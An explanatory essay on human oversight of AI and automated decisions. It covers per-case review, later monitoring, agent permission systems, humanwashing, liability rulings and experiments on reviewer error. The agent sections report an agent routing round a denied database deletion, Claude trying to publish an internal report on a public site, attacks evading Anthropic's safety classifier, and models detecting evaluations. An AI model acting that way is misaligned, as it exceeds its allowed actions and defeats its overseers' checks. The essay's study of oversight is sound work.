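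Defenders can reply that if nobody can attend to each case, the office shouldn't automate the decision, or should automate only as many cases as its staff can handle. On this view, a person's slowness is a useful limit on automation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly allow for restricting a system to conditions it can cope with, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. Susienka argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public deliberation to settle which ones. She also warns that governments that use AI to clear a backlog have less reason to hire and train people who could have cleared it.

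The reply is convincing for prison sentences, where the number of cases is manageable and a mistake does severe harm. It is weaker for housing support, because applicants go without money while they wait, and Susienka concedes that an AI decision may sometimes be better than a late human one. The office could compromise by letting the system grant clear claims and sending every possible refusal to caseworkers, but it would still need most of the 23 staff. If it reserved caseworkers for applicants who complained, the most confident and persistent people would get most of the caseworkers' attention. Binns considers such uneven access to human judgement an injustice in itself.

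## The case for monitoring and correcting afterwards

A full-time reviewer in the benefits office has about 1,600 hours a year, or just under two minutes for each of the 50,000 refusals. Defenders of monitoring would let the letters go out and have the reviewer reopen a random sample afterwards. At 45 minutes a case, the reviewer could check the payslips and phone the applicants for about 2,100 refusals, roughly 40 of which would rest on the back-wages error. Those 40 people would already have gone without money. But a mistake is much easier to recognise as a software fault when it appears 40 times than when it appears once, and once the provider fixes it, it will not affect later applicants.

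Higher volume strengthens this argument. If the system's output doubles, a signing officer has less than a minute for each letter, but a careful review of 2,100 cases still reveals a common fault about as well as before. Correcting afterwards also suits decisions that must be made quickly. A bank can't keep customers waiting at the till while a person approves every card payment, but it can quickly unblock a card when a customer rings to complain.

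### Faults that no single case shows

Suppose the housing system refuses agency workers twice as often as salaried applicants with the same yearly income. Each refusal letter gives a plausible figure, and an officer who reads only one letter has nothing to compare it with. To find the bias, the office would have to compare refusal rates by type of employment across a few thousand cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats fairness between groups as something to monitor across many decisions.

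Drift, a change in a system's performance over time, is also hard to see in a single case. A system may read payslips well until several large employers change their layout. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US standards agency NIST. They conclude that tests before release are valuable but can't account for the conditions of real use. An AI system may respond differently to the same input at different times, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Monitoring can reveal failures that testers did not foresee, which developers can then test for before the next release.

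Monitoring also lets an organisation choose where its staff focus. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic, 2026). This fits the idea that people think harder about a few substantial decisions than about many small ones. It is weak evidence that they catch more errors that way, since users may reject a safe plan as a matter of taste and most single actions are probably harmless.

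### Three layers in a radiology department

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people watch individual outputs and can halt, change or override them before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns over days or weeks and change the AI system, or how people work with it, to prevent future harm. Compliance oversight enforces the law and contracts.

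One of their examples is an AI tool that checks head CT scans for problems such as bleeding in the brain. It marks suspicious areas, estimates how likely a bleed is, moves scans that look urgent up the queue and supplies wording for the report.

| Layer | Who | What they see | When | What they can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting on the scan | One patient's images and history, and the tool's output | While reading the scan | The report, the order of cases and the patient's referral |
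| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports | Weekly or monthly, and after an incident or update | The model, the interface, staff training, and where or whether the hospital uses the tool |
| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm and negligence claims | At periodic audits and after serious incidents | Whether the tool keeps its certification, and on what conditions |

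Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner and the tool starts missing small bleeds in that scanner's images. A radiologist on the night shift spots a bleed the tool missed, corrects the report and calls the neurosurgeons. This protects the patient, but she and a colleague who later corrects another miss may each think theirs was a one-off. At the monthly review, a senior radiologist notices that the overrides cluster on one scanner and began the week it arrived. He can stop the department from using the tool on that scanner and ask the vendor to retrain the tool. If other hospitals report the same fault and the vendor does nothing, a regulator can order retraining or withdraw the certification.

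The monthly review relies on the night-shift radiologists to override the tool when it misses a bleed. If they trust the tool and miss the bleeds too, there is no cluster of overrides to notice, and the hospital must learn of the fault from later scans or from patients who get worse. Gaube and colleagues warn that a tool's failure to flag a scan can give its users false reassurance. In their example the radiologist also signs every report, so none goes out without her approval. The example therefore supports adding systemic oversight to case-by-case review, but it doesn't show that a hospital could let the tool issue reports by itself and rely on the monthly figures.

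Anyone who proposes to remove the gate needs to say which kind of monitoring will replace it, because organisations that promise to "monitor" a system may mean either live monitoring or later review. Live monitoring can still stop a faulty letter, but after a later review the office can only repair the damage and correct the process.

### AI agents on long tasks

This argument is now being tested on AI agents, which can take many actions without stopping. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites one coding-agent run that lasted 25 hours and others that lasted days. If an agent asked for permission once a minute for 25 hours, its user would have to answer 1,500 requests, some in the middle of the night, and the agent would sit idle until each answer came.

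A person may also be unable to judge a single request without following the rest of the task. Deleting a folder is harmless if the agent created it an hour ago, but serious if it holds the only copy of a customer's records. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* adds that agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents working in parallel, so the user no longer sees one sequence of actions. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible for such systems.

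In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told the technology site *The Register* that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing...*, he said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He attributed this to the normalisation of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal. He gave the example of a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day in an emergency room, but after weeks of false alarms misses a real emergency.

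The illustration also counts against monitoring, because the nurse is watching for alarms rather than approving anything, and false alarms have worn down her attention. Replacing approval requests with alerts will therefore help only if the alerts are rare and usually justified. Gaube and colleagues add that people are bad at watching passively for long periods.

Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer human checks, because it sells services for running agents and the checks slow the agents down. Other companies that sell agents agree with Brandwine. Writing for the coding-tool company Cursor, Gomes and McPeak say in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

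### What replaces approval of every action

Amazon starts with limits that people set in advance. According to The Next Web, fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software generates narrower permissions for each task. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends enforcing such limits outside the agent, where nobody can remove them by manipulating the model. This is anticipatory oversight in Baum and Laux's terms if somebody monitors how the limits work and can revise them.

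Limits need revision because an agent may find a way around them. Brandwine described agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, fixate on deleting and recreating it. If the agent lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to do the same thing. Amazon got much better results by also telling the agent why the action would be harmful.

Companies then keep human approval for consequential actions. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises customers to let agents read data freely, require one person's approval for low-risk changes, and apply stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The reviewer should see the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences. If nobody answers in time, the action should normally stay blocked. A reviewer may give standing permission for a routine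 operation, but only for a specific command or resource, because blanket permission removes human oversight from a whole class of actions.

Anthropic went further in replacing human approval in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. An automated classifier checks each action before it happens and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Claude then tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for instructions.

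In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while paid testers rejected 13.6%. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This second comparison is less conclusive because people may choose manual approval for riskier work and a model graded the harm.

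AWS and Anthropic differ on how to sort dangerous actions from safe ones. AWS wants the final decision to follow fixed rules, because a malicious web page or document could cause a language model to classify a dangerous action as routine. Anthropic relies mainly on its classifier, though it also screens incoming material for such attacks.

A classifier can improve when somebody finds its mistakes. The AI safety company Apollo Research gave Anthropic examples of attacks that had got past auto mode, and Anthropic revised the classifier. Apollo then tested the revised version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This supports the claim that correcting a process can prevent errors nobody has yet seen, but the new misses show why the corrected version needs testing too.

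Actions that pass the classifier go into a log. Amazon gives every agent its own identity, so the log records that an agent acted on behalf of a named employee, and the person who deployed the agent remains responsible for any outage it causes. Skai.gr's *AWS* (2026) reports that Matt Garman, the head of AWS, has called for continuous monitoring of agents, along with stricter checks and limits on access.

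Users make a similar shift on their own. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, experienced Claude Code users were more willing than beginners to let it run without approvals, but also interrupted it more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5%. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes Anthropic's researchers as concluding that requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". They would instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. The interruption rates don't show whether users stepped in at the right moments. Interrupting an agent also stops only its remaining steps, so it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

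### Harm that can wait for a correction

Monitoring suits harm that somebody can repair, and its defenders concede that other actions should still wait for a person's approval. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. AWS still has a person approve code as it enters production, because an agent can spread a flawed pattern through many projects before anyone notices. Amazon added reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents that internal documents linked to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI tools directly.

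Monitoring also works only if somebody can see the errors. An applicant who is wrongly refused has a reason to complain, but one who is paid too much may never mention it. Gaube and colleagues warn that aggregate figures can hide clinically important errors, for example if a scan-reading tool got slightly better at detecting common bleeds but much worse at detecting a rare one. Rao and colleagues describe the methods for monitoring deployed AI as immature, and report that organisations share too little information about incidents. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) say that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, within the authority that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three.

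Finally, the organisation has to act on what it learns. Gaube and colleagues list the normalisation of deviance among the risks of systemic oversight. Brandwine's complaint about people who approve actions could therefore apply equally to a committee that sees the same warning on its dashboard every month. Responsibility may also be spread so widely that each member expects another to deal with the problem. Even a determined committee may need the vendor to make the repair. If it discovers the scanner fault in March and the vendor retrains the model in November, patients are safer in the meantime only if somebody at the hospital is willing to switch the tool off.

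## The case that a human in the loop often protects the institution

Sceptics argue that the human in the loop often does more for the organisation that runs the system than for the people it affects. People who debate whether the human should approve the product, decide each case or review the results usually assume that the human is there to protect those affected. Even if the benefits office's signing officer misses nearly every faulty letter, her signature reassures the city council. It may also exempt the office from a law on automated decisions, and it gives the office somebody to blame when a letter is wrong.

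### What 41 policies ask people to do

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, read academic work and news stories, and looked for manuals, policies and court rulings on controversial American tools. These were tools that score criminal defendants by risk and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania decide which reports of abuse and neglect to investigate. The collection includes 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance and ten documents about these tools. Green sorted all 41 by the principle each one emphasised most.

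| Approach | Documents | What it asks for | Green's objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Limits or safeguards where no person takes part, often including a right to ask for one afterwards | Token involvement may be enough to escape the rule |
| Emphasise discretion | 14 | A person who is free to depart from the algorithm's advice | People often depart from it in the wrong cases |
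| Require "meaningful" input | 7 | A person who can disagree, understands the system and weighs other information | No document defines "meaningful" precisely, and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

The counts cover the documents he found and may not show how common each approach is. Ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern the tools he had singled out as controversial.

Green's first finding is that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. Police officers in London who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct about three times as often as they were. American judges override risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants who would have been released based on their scores, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output are meant to help reviewers but can make them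 trust wrong recommendations more. Green drew this evidence from existing research and did not measure how oversight worked under each of the 41 policies. He also cites an exception, an evaluation in which the Allegheny staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

The second finding is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed tool look acceptable without making it safer. Allegheny County argued that its tool would have few, if any, unintended bad effects because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but called it just a "second opinion" when critics objected.

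Green's main example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling on COMPAS risk scores. The court was worried about errors and bias, but allowed judges to consider the scores as long as they used their discretion and received a list of warnings. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because showing a judge the score is pointless if it may never change a sentence. If the score is supposed to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, and the court would need evidence that judges can tell which ones should change.

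In these examples, officials and judges defended a tool by citing human discretion. None of the examples shows that anyone would have abandoned the tool otherwise, so the second finding has less evidence than the first. The Wisconsin case comes closest, because the court made discretion a condition of using the scores.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues model the word "humanwashing" on greenwashing, in which a company advertises the good it does for the environment and leaves out the harm. A humanwashed system may still involve a real person. The benefits office could truthfully say that a trained officer signs every refusal, and let the public assume that she prevents mistakes.

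Wilson and colleagues published their test in May 2026. They first ask whether the person helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions once it is in use. If the person takes part in decisions, they ask what effect the person has, or supposedly has, and what evidence shows it. If the person has no evident effect, they conclude that the claim of a human in the loop is probably humanwashing.

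Suppose the signing officer stopped 310 of last year's 50,000 letters, and a later check confirmed that 270 of the 310 were wrong because of back wages. The office would then have evidence that her review catches errors, but it would also have to admit that she missed about 730 of the 1,000 faulty letters. That is much less reassuring than saying "a trained officer signs every refusal".

The test needs care, because an office that has never measured its reviewer's effect doesn't know that the effect is zero. The office also has to say which effect it is claiming, since catching errors is only one of the jobs a reviewer may have. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to ask people who work with AI systems how often they override or go along with the systems, and to observe these people at work, since their job descriptions may differ greatly from what they do.

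### How a token person can remove a protection

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Brazil, Kenya and other countries have adopted related rules. Such rules can give an organisation a reason to add a person who does nothing useful.

Suppose the benefits office is subject to such a rule and sends its refusals automatically. An applicant can demand that a person look at her case again. The office then hires a clerk who clicks "approve" on several hundred letters an hour. The letters contain the same errors, but for the cost of one salary the office can now argue that its decisions are no longer solely automated and that the applicant has lost her right to a second look. Another office that admitted its process was fully automatic would still have to provide the review.

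Wilson and colleagues see a similar incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU later withdrew. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company had a reason to say that its system had a human in the loop without giving further detail.

Britain's data protection regulator says that a decision still falls under the rule on automated decisions if a human merely rubber-stamps it, and European authorities have said that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". Some guidance also treats agreeing with the algorithm too often as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green objects that overrides prove little, since people tend to override the wrong outputs. By that measure, an officer who rejected one letter in twenty at random would look more independent than a colleague who read every letter carefully and found few mistakes.

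The wording of the rules clearly creates this incentive, but neither Green nor Wilson and colleagues count how many organisations have acted on it. Many of the most controversial tools are used in criminal courts and child-welfare offices, where a person usually makes the final decision already. These institutions therefore rarely need the loophole to avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions.

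### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to shield the people inside from the full force, but in Elish's version the person shields the technology and the institution behind it.

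Blame can fall on the operator without anyone planning it, because the operator was closest to the accident and had a duty to prevent it, while the decisions that made it likely may have been made in meetings years earlier. After the wrongful facial recognition arrest in Detroit, the police department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

The best-known case involving AI is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The car drove itself, and her job was to monitor it live and take over if it made a mistake.

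The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited another second, because Uber had added a delay to stop false alarms from triggering violent braking. The audible warning came about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

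Uber had made other decisions that made safety depend more on the driver. Whenever its software was driving, Uber disabled the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. A few months before the crash, it reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It could check on its drivers by watching recordings from inside the cars, but rarely did. Arizona had encouraged companies to test there and didn't require them to get a safety plan approved first.

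Vasquez could have braked or steered at any time. She was looking down at a phone for much of the final stretch, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with the complacency that automation produces, as well as Arizona's inadequate oversight.

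Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In 2019, prosecutors said they saw no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone, since she had real control over the car and failed to use it. But she had no say in the one-second delay, the disabled brakes or the empty seat beside her. Those decisions made her uninterrupted attention, on a long and mostly uneventful drive, the last protection for anyone in the road. The criminal case dealt only with her lapse in attention.

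### Rulings that hold the organisation responsible

Sometimes an institution tries to blame the machine instead of the human, as the US government did in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case before the US district judge McMahon (2026). In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, ran the process. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications. The grants that ChatGPT classed as DEI included a whaling museum's exhibition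 and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany.

Two people in this process could have acted as a check. Fox had the power to spare grants, but the government couldn't produce a single example of him disagreeing with ChatGPT's explanation and keeping one. Michael McDonald, the acting head of the endowment, hadn't been told that ChatGPT wrote the explanations, but he saw that some of them identified no connection with DEI and asked DOGE to leave those grants alone. Fox and his colleague refused, then sent out the termination letters over McDonald's signature. McMahon called his name on them "a fig leaf".

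The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this because officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. She found that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reported that she permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations.

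The cancellations would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had classified every grant correctly, so the ruling doesn't set a general standard for human review. *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, draws the broader lesson that nominal human involvement may give an organisation only limited protection. It also notes that the prompts and outputs became evidence. An organisation that tells a court its staff reviewed an AI system's work may have to produce records of that review.

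In a German case, the public was the supposed check on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results. When someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, the overview described the company as known for dubious business practices and subscription traps. The system had confused the publisher with unrelated businesses, and the first article it cited didn't mention the publisher. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted an interim injunction ordering Google not to repeat most of the claims.

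Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the audience's ability to disprove a statement with further research does not normally excuse the speaker. The overview read as a complete answer and gave users no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link. It attributed the statements to Google because Google alone controls the AI system and its algorithms.

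The court also considered whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint, but didn't need to decide. The publisher had complained by email and through Google's form, and Google still hadn't compared the overview with its sources. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

That theory may not last. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, describes a 1 June ruling in which a Berlin court refused to treat AI summaries as the search operator's own statements, because users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition rather than damage to reputation, so both rulings can stand, but the courts made very different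 assumptions about how readers understand AI summaries.

### Remove the check or rebuild it

Defenders of human review can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that a badly built check should be fixed rather than removed. McDonald picked out bad explanations from a spreadsheet without knowing where they came from. If DOGE had been obliged to listen to him, some of the grants would have survived. After the Tempe crash, Uber resumed testing with two people in each car and the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Removing the driver instead would have left pedestrians with only the faulty software to protect them.

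Green agrees that nobody yet knows how far better design could improve oversight. One promising method is to make reviewers reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. He also wants researchers to evaluate both training and rules that require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. But he doubts that these measures can fully solve the problem. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making their own. Defenders can fairly reply that in some cases a caseworker knows something relevant, such as that an applicant's former partner controls her bank account, without needing to be better than the system at arithmetic.

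Critics and defenders of human review disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Green's own remedy, public approval based on evidence, would allow reviewers who have been shown to help, and few defenders would insist on keeping a reviewer who has been shown not to. The two sides differ on how common useful reviewers are and on what to assume about untested reviewers.

The experiments Green proposes could settle the first point for a particular office if they compared the present signing officer with a rebuilt check. In the rebuilt check, the officer would work out the applicant's income from the payslips before seeing the draft and could hold any letter without asking permission. If the present arrangement stops 150 of 1,000 faulty letters and the rebuilt one stops 800, the defenders are right about that office. If the rebuilt check stops only 200, or delays thousands of correct letters,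 the sceptics are right. The office should repeat the count after several months of ordinary work, because people are more careful when they know they are in a trial.

Green's second finding needs evidence about managers and politicians. Researchers could follow agencies after a serious error and record whether they repaired the system or only disciplined the reviewer. They could also ask city councillors to vote on a tool, giving them all the same overall error rate but telling some that it has a human reviewer and others that it has none. If the tool won more votes among those told about a reviewer, the reviewer would be reassuring councillors without lowering the error rate.

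The budget would be informative too. If the rebuilt check took 15 minutes a letter, 50,000 letters would need 12,500 hours, or about eight full-time officers instead of one. The defenders' reply depends on the organisation's willingness to pay for those officers. If an office knows its present check fails, refuses to fund a better one and still tells applicants that a person signs every letter, it is doing what the sceptics describe.

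## Can reviewers catch the errors an AI system makes?

How far a reviewer lowers an AI system's error rate depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The errors left after review are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced:

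final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly overturns 1% of correct outputs. The table shows what happens to 10,000 outputs from systems of different quality.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 90 | 690 (6.9%) |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 (about 4.0%) |
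| 2% | 200 | 80 | 98 | 218 (about 2.2%) |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 (about 1.6%) |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a stronger system leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to overturn by mistake. Reviewing that reduces errors with a weak system therefore adds them with a strong one. Review lowers the error rate only if e is greater than f/(d + f), which for this reviewer is about 2.4%. To improve a system that errs 1% of the time, someone who catches 40% of errors would have to overturn fewer than about four in every 1,000 correct outputs.

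The housing system's 1,000 faulty letters are 2% of its 50,000 refusals. A signing officer with these habits would stop 400 wrong refusals and overturn 490 right ones, adding 90 mistakes overall. But a wrong refusal can do more harm, because a family may lose its home. Wrongly overturning a refusal costs the office some money, or only causes a delay if a colleague looks at the case again. If one wrong refusal does as much harm as five wrong payments, the officer is well worth having.

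The formula is only as accurate as the values of d and f, which vary with the task, the system's past record and how it presents its answers. Most of the evidence on these values comes from experiments in which researchers know the right answer and control the output people see from the AI system.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice when an AI system gets worse. The 48 participants, 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students, each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from a system that had supposedly scored 96% in validation. The recommendations were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten.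 For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as a further clue that the system had malfunctioned.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation, so their involvement raised the error rate from 10% to about 19%. In the later blocks they did better than the failing system, but worse than people working without it. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58% of the errors, compared with the roughly 50% they would have caught by tossing a coin.

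Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Their average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while its accuracy fell from 90% to zero.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the original recommendations, while the other half saw versions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

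The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

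Everyone in that trial had AI advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals did make that comparison. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct advice helped greatly in that study, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy well below its level without AI.

Experienced reviewers may catch more of an AI system's errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from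 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

### When the system is better than its reviewer

Studies that plant errors measure how people respond to bad advice, but most advice from a working system is good. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians with CORA, a language model that looks up and cites medical sources and that made its own mistakes. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

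That is a good result for doctors who use CORA as an adviser, but less good if they are there to review CORA's decisions. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have done better to accept all its answers. When CORA was wrong, they ended with the right answer in 31 of 92 decisions, which makes d about 34%. When it was right, they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of 644, which makes f about 10%. In nearly all of those 67, a doctor stuck to their own mistake. With those values of d and f, the doctors could improve only a system that erred more than about 24% of the time.

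Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The doctors using CORA met the second standard but not the first. The heart-sound participants failed the first standard while the system was reliable and the second once it wasn't. For both kinds of failure, Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. The newer trials add detail about how people cause these failures, by adopting bad advice or rejecting good advice.

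Reviewers also reject correct AI output, a problem that gets less attention than their failure to catch errors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that doctors often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and that critics therefore think a human reviewing a stronger system adds noise. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

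Reviewers need to tell good advice from bad, and citations don't reliably help them do it. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors to judge whether each of CORA's sources supported its answer. When a doctor was right and CORA wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The citations may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers did not assign persuasive ones at random and trickier questions may have produced more of them. Still, a doctor who checks the source, as a careful reviewer should, can find apparent support and end up wrong. Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* also describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of those recommendations did not eliminate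 the harm.

### Reviewers with preferences of their own

Reviewers can also fail to catch discrimination, because they may share the bias or introduce a different one. Baum and Laux cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen, which found that showing people algorithmic risk scores could make their decisions worse and less fair in some cases. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since run a much larger experiment with professionals, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues.

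The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire, or whom to lend to, from 12 pairs of applicants. One group decided alone. A second group saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

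Participants were equally likely to follow either model, and Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that they did so in 55% of cases. Picking at random from each pair would match the recommendation about half the time, so this isn't blind obedience. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre's policy-design group, described the overseers as having largely ignored the AI's advice. Overseers overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, and Germans tended to prefer Germans while Italians preferred Italians. The fair model reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias, so the reviewers undid part of what its designers had achieved.

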